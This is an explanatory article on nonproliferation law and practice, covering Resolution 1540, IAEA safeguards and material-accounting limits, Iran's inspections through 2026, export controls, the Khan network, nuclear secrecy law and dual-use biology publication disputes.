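| Country | What happens there | What Resolution 1540 requires | What happens if it has no such law |
|---|---|---|---|
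| A | The buyer places and pays for the order | A law against attempting, assisting or financing the project (paragraph 2) | Police may have no offence for which to arrest the buyer |
| B | The firm exports the parts | Export licensing, end-user checks and border enforcement (paragraph 3) | The parts can leave legally if the firm does not know their purpose |
| C | The partners receive the parts and start work | A law against making the weapon (paragraph 2) and border controls (paragraph 3) | Police may have no legal basis to raid the workshop |

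B has the best chance of stopping the project early, since its officials can refuse a licence before anything ships. If B has no export law, a careful shipping company might still notice something. The logistics group DHL told UN officials in 2026 that it screens shipments, customers and vendors, including against UN, American and EU sanctions lists, though a buyer with no record would not be on those lists.

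A missing law in A can also hinder the other two countries. Suppose C's police raid the workshop and C asks A to extradite the buyer. A's courts might refuse, because countries commonly extradite people only for conduct that is a crime in both places. The nuclear terrorism convention would then require A to submit the case to its own prosecutors if A had joined it and the buyer's part in the plan was one of its offences, but Resolution 1540 would not. Ordering parts might come too early to count as an attempt to make a device, though it could count as a contribution to the partners' crime.

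If C is the country with no law, A and B can still prosecute the people within their reach, but neither can send police into C without its consent. C would breach its duty to the Security Council, but the Council would have to agree on a response, and any permanent member could veto one.

### How far a treaty-based crime may reach

A legislature can also write its law too broadly. Most of the US Supreme Court thought Congress had done so when it copied the CWC's definition of a chemical weapon into American criminal law almost word for word. The definition covers any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm, unless the holder has a permitted purpose such as industry or research. That breadth is useful in a treaty because it stops a government from escaping the ban with a newly invented poison, but in a criminal statute it can turn an ordinary assault into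 a chemical weapons case.

*Bond v. United States* (2014) began when Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania woman, learned that a close friend was pregnant by Bond's husband. Over several months, Bond put irritant chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob. The friend suffered one minor burn on a thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond with possessing and using a chemical weapon, and a court sentenced her to six years in prison.

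All nine justices agreed that the chemical weapons conviction could not stand, but they disagreed about why. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six of them, reasoned that American states, not the federal government, normally punish local assaults. Congress would have to say clearly that it meant to change this, and a general definition taken from a treaty on chemical warfare was not clear enough. Roberts added that the CWC lets each member carry it out in line with its own constitution. Federal prosecutors could still use the law against terrorism, assassination and acts that might cause mass suffering.

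Justice Scalia thought the statute plainly covered Bond's conduct, and objected that people should not have to weigh all the circumstances of an act to find out whether it is a federal crime. He would have held that Congress had no constitutional power to reach her conduct. That view was difficult to reconcile with a 1920 precedent, *Missouri v. Holland*, which suggests that Congress may pass any law needed to carry out a valid treaty, even on matters otherwise left to the states. Because the majority read the statute narrowly, it did not have to decide whether that precedent was right.

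## Controls on nuclear material and equipment

Most governments with a nuclear industry were accounting for their material, guarding it and controlling exports decades before Resolution 1540 required it. They had built these arrangements mainly to watch each other.

### How safeguards work

Safeguards are the IAEA's accounting, monitoring and inspection of nuclear material. NPT members without nuclear weapons must accept them on all their nuclear material, in five steps.

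1. **The state declares its material.** It gives the IAEA an inventory and the design of every facility that handles the material, and reports later changes.
2. **Operators keep accounts.** Each plant records what arrives, what leaves and what remains. A national office collects the figures and sends them to the IAEA.
3. **Inspectors measure.** They compare the plant's books with the state's reports, count items, weigh containers and send samples to a laboratory.
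4. **Inspectors seal and film.** Seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved or opened something between visits.
5. **The IAEA draws a conclusion.** Once a year it decides, for each state, whether it can say that the declared material stayed in peaceful use.

The operator in step 2 is often a private company. If an employee steals material, the theft leaves a gap in the same accounts that would reveal a government diverting material, so safeguards also offer some protection against insiders.

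The five nuclear-weapon states choose which civilian sites to open to inspectors. In a statement reproduced by Hiroshima for Peace, the United States said it was consulting the IAEA on how to verify the disposal of 40 tons of surplus plutonium. If it keeps to that plan, inspectors may see some of the plutonium it is now offering to private companies.

### How much material, and how soon

Inspectors need to know how much missing material matters and how quickly they must detect the loss. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. It also sets goals for how soon inspectors should detect the diversion of that amount.

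| Material | Significant quantity | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, unirradiated | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more), unirradiated | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Either of these in irradiated fuel | The same | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium (under 20%) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The uranium figures count only the uranium-235, so the total weight of uranium is higher. The time limits reflect how much work it would take to make a weapon from each material. The limit is longer for spent fuel than for separated plutonium because someone would first have to extract the plutonium from the fuel.

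These goals mostly determine how often inspectors visit, and meeting the schedule does not guarantee that they would catch a diversion. One critique of the system calls uranium enrichment and spent fuel reprocessing "unsafeguardable", and identifies "bulk" plants, which handle material as powder, liquid or gas, as the hardest places to inspect. Inspectors at a power station can count fuel assemblies by serial number, but at a bulk plant they must rely on measurements because there are no separate items to count.

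### The accounting equation

At the end of each accounting period, the operator of a bulk plant calculates its material unaccounted for:

**material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock**

Suppose a plant starts the year with 400 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and has 470 kg at the end. Its material unaccounted for is 400 + 8,000 − 7,900 − 470 = 30 kg. That is nearly four significant quantities, but it may not mean that anything is missing. Plutonium sticks to pipes and gets into waste, and every measurement is slightly wrong. Plants from which no plutonium has been taken often report a figure above or below zero.

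Inspectors must tell a theft from a measurement error. If measurement uncertainty is 1% of the 8,000 kg that passes through in a year, the standard error, or typical size of the error, is 80 kg. To raise a false alarm no more than one time in twenty, inspectors must ignore any apparent loss below about 1.65 standard errors, or 132 kg. They will catch a real loss at least nineteen times in twenty only if it exceeds that threshold by another 1.65 standard errors. The smallest loss that accounting alone can reliably detect is therefore 3.3 standard errors, which is about 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

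Smaller losses are almost undetectable. If someone took 8 kg, the chance of an alarm would rise from 5% to about 6%. To detect that loss reliably, the plant would need a standard error of 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of what it handles.

The example is close to a well-known calculation. In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology examined large plutonium plants for the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington research group, and put the threshold at around 30 significant quantities. The threshold depends on the size of the plant and the quality of its instruments, but no plausible adjustment brings it near one significant quantity. *Can nuclear fuel production in Iran and elsewhere be safeguarded against diversion* calls Miller's paper "seminal" and urges the IAEA to improve basic accounting at declared plants before it concentrates on newer methods.

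Experience at two plants supports Miller. In 2003 Japan disclosed that its Tokai reprocessing plant had accumulated a plutonium shortfall of 206 kg since 1977. After months of recalculation, officials attributed all but 59 kg to waste, radioactive decay and overestimates of how much plutonium the plant had received. At Britain's Thorp plant, a broken pipe leaked liquid containing about 160 kg of plutonium into a sealed cell for months before staff found the leak in April 2005. Nobody had stolen anything in either case, but it took a long time to work out from the accounts where a large amount of plutonium was.

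### What seals, cameras and more frequent balances add

The simplest way to detect smaller losses is to take inventory more often. A plant that does so monthly handles about 667 kg in each period, so a 1% uncertainty gives a standard error of 6.7 kg and a detection threshold of about 22 kg. That is still nearly three significant quantities, but it is one-twelfth of the threshold for an annual inventory, and any alarm would come within weeks.

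A thief could take a little material each month, and how well monthly accounts would reveal this depends on the kind of measurement error. If each month's errors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the standard error for the year is about 23 kg, which gives a threshold of 76 kg. If a badly calibrated instrument is wrong in the same direction every month, the errors add up and the annual threshold goes back to 264 kg.

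Frequent balances also produce more false alarms. If a plant is tested twelve times a year and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, there is a 46% chance of at least one false alarm that year even when no material is missing. Operators also dislike frequent balances because a full inventory can mean stopping the plant and cleaning it out. At modern plants, they therefore estimate the material inside tanks and pipes while the plant runs, which is quicker but adds error.

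Once inspectors have measured and sealed a container, they can rely on that measurement as long as the seal is intact. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge. At a bulk plant, cameras and radiation detectors can monitor the doors and other routes by which plutonium might leave, so a thief would have to evade them as well as the material accounting.

Cameras and seals do not measure how much material is missing, though, so inspectors have to measure again if a seal breaks or a camera fails. Together, these methods make diverting material from a declared plant much riskier than the 264 kg figure suggests, but they do not let the IAEA state with confidence that a large plant has lost less than 8 kg.

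### What Iraq hid

Better accounting would not have exposed Iraq's weapons programme, because Iraq kept the programme out of its accounts altogether.

Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted safeguards. Inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha nuclear centre near Baghdad, checked the declared fuel of its research reactors, and found nothing wrong with it. In other buildings at the same centre, and at undeclared sites elsewhere, Iraqi scientists were working on uranium enrichment and on a weapon.

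The programme came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War. In April 1991 the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. That June, Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of a team photographing trucks loaded with enrichment equipment. In September, officials held another team in a Baghdad car park for four days because it would not hand back documents on the weapons programme. Inspectors eventually uncovered several enrichment projects, none of which had produced enough material for a bomb. They also learned that, after invading Kuwait, Iraq had started a crash effort to use its safeguarded reactor fuel for a weapon, but the war stopped it.

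The IAEA had been checking whether states' declarations were correct without seriously checking whether they were complete. It arguably had the legal right to do both, because safeguards agreements cover all of a state's nuclear material, declared or not, and allow special inspections outside declared sites. In practice, inspectors went to agreed points in declared buildings and had little information about where else to look.

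The IAEA's Board of Governors, a group of member states that oversees the agency, tightened the rules on new nuclear facilities in 1992. Before then, a state did not have to submit a facility's design until about 180 days before the facility received nuclear material. Under the revised rule, known as modified Code 3.1, a state must submit the design as soon as it decides to build.

### The Additional Protocol

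The larger reform was the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement whose model text the Board approved in 1997. It expanded what states report and where inspectors can go.

- **More reporting.** States describe their uranium mines, their research on the fuel cycle even where it uses no nuclear material, the manufacture of items such as centrifuge components, and exports of specialised equipment.
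- **More access.** Inspectors can ask to visit any building on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there. They can also visit other locations to resolve a question.
- **Environmental samples.** Inspectors can wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of nuclear material, which are very hard to clean away.

A state can limit what inspectors see to protect commercial secrets, as long as the inspectors can still answer the question they came to resolve. This matters to private firms because the protocol opens their workshops to foreign inspectors for the first time.

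Under the protocol, the IAEA may conclude, usually after several years of work, that *all* of a state's nuclear material stayed in peaceful use. Without the protocol, it can normally conclude this only about the material the state declared. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, 182 states had comprehensive agreements in force in 2024, and 137 of them also had an Additional Protocol. The IAEA reached the broader conclusion for 75 of the 137 and the narrower one for 61.

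The protocol's main weakness is that it is voluntary. Forty-five states with comprehensive agreements did not have a protocol in force, and a government that wants to hide nuclear activity has an obvious reason not to adopt one.

### What inspectors can verify in Iran

Iran shows how quickly inspectors can lose track of material they have measured. It applied the Additional Protocol provisionally from 2003 to 2006 and again under the 2015 nuclear deal. In February 2021 it stopped applying both the protocol and modified Code 3.1. Inspectors lost access to the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, but they continued to inspect the enrichment plants and measure the uranium.

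That ended on 13 June 2025, when Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June. By the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

Inspections then partly resumed. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (February 2026) records visits to every undamaged facility except one power station in early construction that had no nuclear material. Iran gave inspectors no access to the bombed facilities. Iran and the IAEA had agreed inspection procedures for all sites in September 2025, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November, on the day the Board passed a resolution asking for more reporting on its programme. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and inspections stopped once more.

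Since then, inspectors have reached only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, in June and September 2026.

| | What the IAEA knew by November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bushehr power plant | Inspectors visited on 12–15 September 2026 |
| Other undamaged facilities | No visits since February 2026 |
| Bombed facilities | No visits since the attacks of June 2025 |
| Highly enriched uranium | Present amount and location unknown |
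| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | Never inspected; exact location unknown |
| Centrifuge workshops | No access since February 2021 |

Iran's enriched uranium is the most urgent problem. In its June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% when the bombing began. Inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of it. At 60%, that stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or ten to eleven significant quantities. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told the Associated Press that it could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran chose to build them, but that this did not mean Iran had one (Liechtenstein (2026), *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*).

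The IAEA aims to check such material every month, but it has not been able to check this stock for about seventeen months. Satellite pictures have shown regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the stock, but they cannot show what the vehicles carried.

Iran declared the new plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there the next day, when the bombing started. In November 2026 the IAEA told its members that it did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe it is in the same tunnel network. Inspectors have also had no access to the centrifuge workshops for more than five years, so they cannot say how many centrifuges Iran could install at the plant or anywhere else.

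None of this proves that Iran has diverted any material. According to a June resolution of the IAEA's Board, also titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the agency could not draw a conclusion for 2025 about the declared material it had been unable to verify. That is still a serious failure, because the purpose of safeguards is to provide assurance.

Iran blames the attacks on its nuclear sites for the halt in inspections. In November it told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not go ahead while the American president was threatening further strikes, as Liechtenstein reported. It was also worried about confidentiality, because the United States had offered up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that inspectors were ready to return and that there was no technical obstacle (Murphy, 2026,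 *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

Each side is partly right about the history. The IAEA Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement on 12 June 2025, the day before the first attack, over undeclared material and activities at several sites, so the bombing cannot have caused those failures. But inspectors were still measuring Iran's enriched uranium until the attacks, and they lost track of it because of the attacks. The IAEA is legally right that Iran cannot suspend its obligations under any circumstances, but Iran still has an incentive to hide the location of a stockpile that its enemies may bomb.

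The Board's statute required it to report its finding of a breach to the Security Council, but the Board delayed for more than a year to give Iran time to cooperate, as the four Western powers recounted in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). It made the report in September 2026, the first such referral of Iran in twenty years, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The vote was reportedly 23 to 3, with eight abstentions. Iran's foreign ministry dismissed the resolution as "fundamentally irrelevant" (Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026)). The report went to a Council whose members could not agree on who should chair its Iran sanctions committee.

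### Guards, and less to guard

Safeguards can reveal a theft but cannot stop one, so governments also rely on physical protection, which includes fences, alarms, vaults, armed guards and background checks on staff.

The physical protection convention sorts material into three categories by type and amount. The strictest rules start at 2 kg of unirradiated plutonium or 5 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, well below a significant quantity. These low thresholds make sense because a thief could steal from several places. Governments usually also define the attackers a site must be able to defeat, including dishonest employees, and require the operator, public or private, to plan for them. The IAEA publishes detailed, non-binding recommendations.

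Strict rules can fail badly in practice. In July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee and reached the outer wall of the building that stores much of the United States' highly enriched uranium. Some of the cameras were broken, and guards responded slowly because they were so used to false alarms. The activists painted slogans and waited to be arrested. Y-12 is one of the best-funded sites in the world, so a university reactor with a few guards is a greater worry.

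The surest protection is to keep no weapons-usable material on the site. Starting in the 1950s, the United States and the Soviet Union supplied other countries with research reactors, many of which ran on highly enriched uranium. In 1978 the United States began helping operators switch to fuel enriched below 20%, and the Soviet Union started similar work. Supplier countries have since taken back much of the old fuel, and more than thirty countries have given up all their highly enriched uranium. Large producers of medical isotopes have also switched to low-enriched uranium.

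Some of the removals were urgent. In 1994 an American team flew about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium out of a poorly protected factory in Kazakhstan, with the Kazakh government's agreement. In 2002 the Nuclear Threat Initiative paid part of the cost of clearing a reactor site in Serbia, because the American government lacked authority to fund the environmental clean-up that Serbia wanted in return.

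Progress has been slower at reactors whose performance depends on highly enriched fuel, and military stocks are far larger than civilian ones. Even so, removal is probably the most dependable of these controls, because a site that has given up its material no longer relies on honest staff or working cameras for its security. This is why critics of the American plan to supply plutonium to start-ups regard the plan as a step backwards.

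### Export lists and catch-all rules

A state or group that cannot get fissile material might try to buy the equipment to make it. Article III of the NPT therefore forbids members to supply a state without nuclear weapons with nuclear material, or with equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing it, unless safeguards will cover the material.

The treaty does not name the equipment. In 1971 a group of supplier countries began meeting under a Swiss official, Claude Zangger, to agree on a list, which they published in 1974. It is called the trigger list because exporting anything on it triggers a requirement for safeguards.

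India tested a nuclear explosive that year, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In guidelines published in 1978, the group added controls on technology and asked for restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants. The group now has 48 member governments.

Both lists omitted much of what Iraq had bought. Iraqi agents, often buying from Western European firms, had ordered machine tools, metals and electronics that ordinary factories also use. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group therefore added a second list to cover these dual-use goods. Its members also agreed to supply major nuclear items only to countries that accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, though in 2008 they exempted India.

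| Control | What it covers | What happens before export |
|---|---|---|
| Zangger Committee list | Nuclear material and specially designed equipment | The recipient must accept safeguards on the material |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, first list | Similar items, plus technology | The recipient must normally have safeguards on all its nuclear material |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, second list | Dual-use goods with civilian and nuclear uses | The exporter needs a licence, and officials assess the end user |
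| Catch-all rule | Anything, if it is meant for a weapon | The exporter needs a licence once it knows, or officials warn it, of that use |

No list can include every useful part, and a buyer can order something just below the listed specification. Catch-all rules are meant to close these gaps by basing the licence requirement on the customer rather than the product. A firm that could freely sell an unlisted pump to a dairy needs a licence if it knows the pump is for a weapons programme. The European Union and the United States both have such rules, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group added one to its guidelines in 2004.

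How well a catch-all rule works depends on what exporters and officials know. A firm that asks no questions may not know where its goods will end up, so governments share intelligence with companies and warn them about particular buyers. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group tell each other when they refuse a licence, which makes it harder for a buyer refused in one country to get the goods from another.

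Neither group's rules are legally binding, so they take effect only where a government writes them into its own law. Resolution 1540 requires countries to have effective export controls but doesn't require them to adopt either group's list. A buyer can still look for a country that belongs to neither group and has no export control law.

### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, built a business by exploiting that gap. In the early 1970s he worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European enrichment company, and took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan. In 1983 a Dutch court convicted him in his absence of attempting to obtain secret information, but an appeal court overturned the conviction because he had not been properly summoned.

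Khan ran Pakistan's enrichment programme with equipment from foreign suppliers, many of whom he had met in Europe. In the late 1980s, he and several of these suppliers began selling to other countries. Iran, Libya and North Korea received centrifuge technology.

The business worked like any other international supply chain. Engineers and middlemen from Switzerland, Germany, South Africa and elsewhere arranged the work, and a trading office operated in Dubai. A factory in Malaysia made thousands of centrifuge parts. Its owners said they thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry, and Malaysian police accepted this. Malaysia was not in the Nuclear Suppliers Group and had no comprehensive export-control law until 2010. Each firm saw only its own order, and the officials who might have recognised the whole project worked in countries the goods never passed through.

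Intelligence agencies, rather than customs officers or IAEA inspectors, broke up the network. American and British agencies had followed it for years and recruited people inside it. In October 2003 they arranged for a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, to divert to the Italian port of Taranto on its way to Libya. Officials there removed containers of centrifuge parts made in Malaysia. Libya was already negotiating with Britain and the United States, and in December it announced that it would give up its weapons programmes. It then handed over equipment and records that exposed many of the suppliers.

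Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004 and claimed to have acted without the government's approval. President Musharraf pardoned him the next day and kept him under house arrest, but did not let foreign investigators question him. Many analysts doubt that he could have moved so much equipment without help from the military, particularly to North Korea, which was selling missiles to Pakistan at the time. The network was privately organised and its profits went to private individuals, but a state may have protected it.

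Its customers were governments too. There is no evidence that the network sold centrifuges to a terrorist group, which would have needed a large plant and years of work to use them. The case shows that private sellers can weaken controls between states, but not that a private group could have built a bomb with what they sold.

The punishments were light for what the network had done. German, Swiss and South African courts convicted some of its members, but most served short terms or received suspended sentences. The Swiss case was difficult partly because three of the accused, an engineer and his two sons, had helped the CIA.

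Their computers held nuclear weapon designs. The Swiss government had the files destroyed, saying it wanted to keep them from terrorists, but it could not determine whether others in the network had copies.

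## Controls on weapons knowledge

Weapons knowledge, such as the designs on the Khan network's computers, is hard to control because people can copy it or work it out for themselves.

Physicists tried to keep nuclear knowledge secret before any government did. In early 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist at Columbia University, began asking colleagues to hold back papers on uranium fission for fear that Nazi Germany would use them. The first attempts failed, but by mid-1940 a committee of American scientists was screening papers on fission before publication. Journals would eventually print withheld papers with their original dates, so authors would not lose credit.

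Withholding papers may have affected the war. According to *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of the secrecy rules, one withheld paper reported that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists measured graphite incorrectly, dismissed it, and relied on heavy water, which they could never get enough of. But a Soviet physicist noticed how few nuclear articles American journals were printing and concluded that the United States had made the subject secret.

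### Secret from the moment it exists

Congress put nuclear secrecy into law in section 10 of the 1946 Act. That section defined Restricted Data as "all data concerning" the manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of fissile material, or the use of that material to produce power. The only exception was data that the Atomic Energy Commission decided it could safely publish.

Under what lawyers call the "born secret" rule, Restricted Data is secret until an official releases it, whereas other information is normally open until an official classifies it. The definition of Restricted Data does not depend on who produced the information, so a professor's own calculation can be secret before any official has seen it.

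Congress punished some ways of handling the data:

- **Disclosing it with intent** to injure the United States or help a foreign nation carried up to twenty years in prison and a $20,000 fine. If the aim was to injure the United States, a jury could recommend death or life imprisonment.
- **Disclosing it with reason to believe** that someone would use it for either purpose carried up to ten years and a $10,000 fine.
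- **Acquiring it with intent** carried the same penalties as disclosing it with intent.

The ten-year maximum was twice the Act's maximum for building a bomb without hostile intent. But section 10 did not make innocent disclosure of the data a crime, so the crime was much narrower than the definition of secret information. Prosecutors also needed the Attorney General's express direction to bring a case.

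The secrecy rule became a problem once Congress wanted private reactors, because companies needed secret information to design them. In the 1954 Act, Congress kept the Restricted Data category but told the Commission to review the data continuously and release whatever it safely could. In 1955 the Commission began issuing access permits, which let firms see Restricted Data relevant to civilian work if their staff passed background checks. Congress also added a lesser offence, under which employees, contractors and licensees could be fined for knowingly giving the data to an unauthorised person, even if they meant no harm.

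The government has since released most information about power reactors, but much of the technology for enriching uranium is still secret. A private Australian company, Silex Systems, developed the laser process that Global Laser Enrichment plans to use in Paducah. In 2001 the Department of Energy classified parts of the process as Restricted Data.

### Why nobody can patent a bomb

A patent lets an inventor stop others from using an invention for some years, and in return the inventor must publish how it works. A patent on an atomic bomb would therefore spread the secret and give a private owner a legal claim over the weapon.

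Congress did not give its reasons in the Act, but according to WVIA (2008), an American public broadcaster, officials had feared during the war that scientists with patents might try to control how their inventions were used, or that someone abroad might patent an invention first. Szilard had wanted payment for a patent on nuclear chain reactions that he filed before the American bomb project began. The government responded by secretly trying to acquire the patent rights to the whole field. *Patenting the bomb* describes this as an ad hoc attempt at legal control.

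Section 11 of the 1946 Act replaced this improvised system. It barred patents on inventions useful only for atomic weapons or for producing fissile material, cancelled existing ones, and compensated their owners. If an invention had other uses, its owner could keep the patent but could not enforce it against weapons work. Inventors had to report relevant discoveries to the Commission, usually within sixty days, and could apply for a reward.

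Congress later narrowed the patent ban to inventions useful solely in atomic weapons (*42 USC 2181*). A company can therefore patent a new way to enrich uranium, although the government can order the application kept secret.

### The magazine that explained the hydrogen bomb

In 1979 the government used the born-secret rule against Howard Morland, a writer who had never had a security clearance and had taken only a few undergraduate science courses. He spent six months reading published material, touring weapons plants and interviewing staff, then wrote an article on how a hydrogen bomb works for *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly. He wanted to show that secrecy was keeping citizens out of the debate about nuclear weapons. The editors sent a draft to the Department of Energy for comment, and the department went to court to stop publication.

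The government admitted that some of the material was public but argued that separate facts could become secret when combined. The magazine replied that any diligent reader could find the same information, and that a court could not forbid publication in peacetime based on guesswork.

In March 1979, Judge Robert Warren sided with the government in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979) and issued an injunction against the magazine, which he believed was the first of its kind against a publication in American history. He accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because a hydrogen bomb requires a large industry and many skilled people, but he thought it could help a medium-sized country build one faster. He also reasoned that a mistaken ban could be corrected later, whereas mistakenly allowing publication could lead to nuclear war.

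Almost any restriction looks justified if the alternative is a chance of nuclear war, however small, so that argument works only if the judge also estimates how much publication would raise the risk. Warren cited the Secretaries of State and Defense, who said publication would make the spread of hydrogen bombs more likely, but the opinion gives no estimate of how much more likely.

The injunction lasted about six months. Scientists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator about information that was already public, and the Department of Energy classified their letter. Seven newspapers printed it anyway, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published another letter, from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, explaining what he had worked out as a hobby. The government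 then dropped its case, and *The Progressive* ran Morland's article in November.

The lawsuit had also confirmed part of the secret, because officials who swore that the article was dangerous in effect told the public that Morland had got the main ideas right.

American courts rarely allow prior restraints, which are orders forbidding publication in advance. The appeal might have settled whether the government can obtain one against someone who combines public facts, and whether Congress can make a private person's own ideas secret. But the Seventh Circuit dismissed the case on 1 October 1979 without deciding either question (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*). Warren's opinion does not bind other courts, and the Justice Department announced in 1980 that it would not prosecute anyone over the affair.

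### The Nth Country Experiment

The government had already tested how much protection nuclear secrecy gave. In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon using only published sources. A third, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. Officials called this the Nth Country Experiment because they wanted to know how easily the next country, whichever it was, could design a bomb.

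The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that obtains and publishes government records, describes the rules. The physicists had to produce a "credible" design with a militarily significant yield. They could use unclassified computer and technical support, but could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody's facial expression gave them a hint. They needed top-level clearances even though they were supposed to avoid secrets, because the born-secret rule applied to whatever they invented.

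They finished in April 1967, after about three person-years of work. The laboratory concluded that a government with limited resources could develop a credible weapon, and a State Department notice called the design "workable". Dobson later recalled that James Frank, a senior weapons designer, had told them their bomb would have exploded with a force "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima".

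Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, questioned whether the experiment had succeeded. He pointed out that censors had removed most of the laboratory's assessment and that the surviving passages cast doubt on the predicted yield. The closest thing to evidence of success he could find was Frank's remark, reported decades later. The records published in 2025 weaken this objection somewhat, since they show that Frank was already telling officials in the 1960s that the experiment had worked. But nobody built or tested the bomb, and the detailed assessment is still secret.

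Even with a sound design, the physicists would still have had most of the work of building a weapon ahead of them. They had no fissile material and did not have to make or assemble anything. The laboratory's report estimated that a typical plutonium production complex would cost $60 million in 1960s money and need several hundred people to run it. Frank also doubted that just any three physicists could have done as well, because the laboratory had chosen these three from the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates.

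### Skills that nobody writes down

Building a weapon also takes tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and cannot fully put into words. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that this knowledge is crucial to nuclear weapons and disappears when practice stops. If the experienced designers died without training successors, a later generation would have to relearn much of the craft, so the world could uninvent nuclear weapons in that limited sense.

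Mackenzie and Spinardi's best evidence comes from countries that tried to copy the first American design. Their newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, recounts how the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description in 1945. Soviet scientists still needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent the bomb. Britain also took longer, although several of its scientists had worked on the original.

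The Soviet delay does not measure the effect of missing skills alone, because the country also had to build a plutonium industry after a devastating war. The two sociologists acknowledge this, and they accept that people willing to take short cuts might make a crude device fairly quickly. The need for tacit knowledge is therefore probably a bigger obstacle to building a reliable arsenal than to building a single bomb.

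Their argument is compatible with the Livermore result. The three physicists showed that good scientists could work out much of the written knowledge themselves, and the Soviet case suggests that written knowledge alone was not enough to build a bomb. If so, secrecy rules protect the part of weapons knowledge that outsiders can most easily reproduce.

### Bird flu and mirror life

Biology has no equivalent of Restricted Data. The US government can classify research that it funds or controls, but a privately developed result about a virus is not automatically classified. Decisions about publishing dangerous results therefore fall mainly to scientists, funders and journals.

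Controlling weapons knowledge can be awkward, as a dispute over H5N1 bird flu showed. The virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but did not spread easily between people. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's group in the Netherlands submitted a paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in the United States submitted one to *Nature*. Each paper reported a modified strain that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-ins for humans in flu research.

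That December an American advisory board, fearing a deliberate release or an accident, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. Opponents replied that health officials needed those details to recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses, and that nobody had a workable system for sharing the details only with people who had good reason to see them. In January 2012 leading flu researchers announced a sixty-day pause in such experiments, but the pause lasted a year.

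Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February favoured full publication. In March the advisory board reviewed revised papers and changed its mind, voting for publication unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by twelve to six on Fouchier's. Both appeared in full within three months.

The Dutch government instead treated Fouchier's paper as an export that required a licence. Fouchier applied under protest and received one. A Dutch court agreed in 2013 that the paper had needed a licence, but an appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether a licence was required.

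Officials intervened only after the experiments were over and other scientists had seen the results. The scientists who warned about mirror life acted at a much earlier stage of research. Many biological molecules can take left-handed or right-handed forms, but life generally uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms, so human immune systems might fail to recognise it.

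In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* against creating such an organism. Some of them had spent years working towards it. Two of the scientists explained in Think Global Health that the group thought someone could build one within ten to thirty years. Nobody had made one yet, so stopping the work would not take away any existing product.

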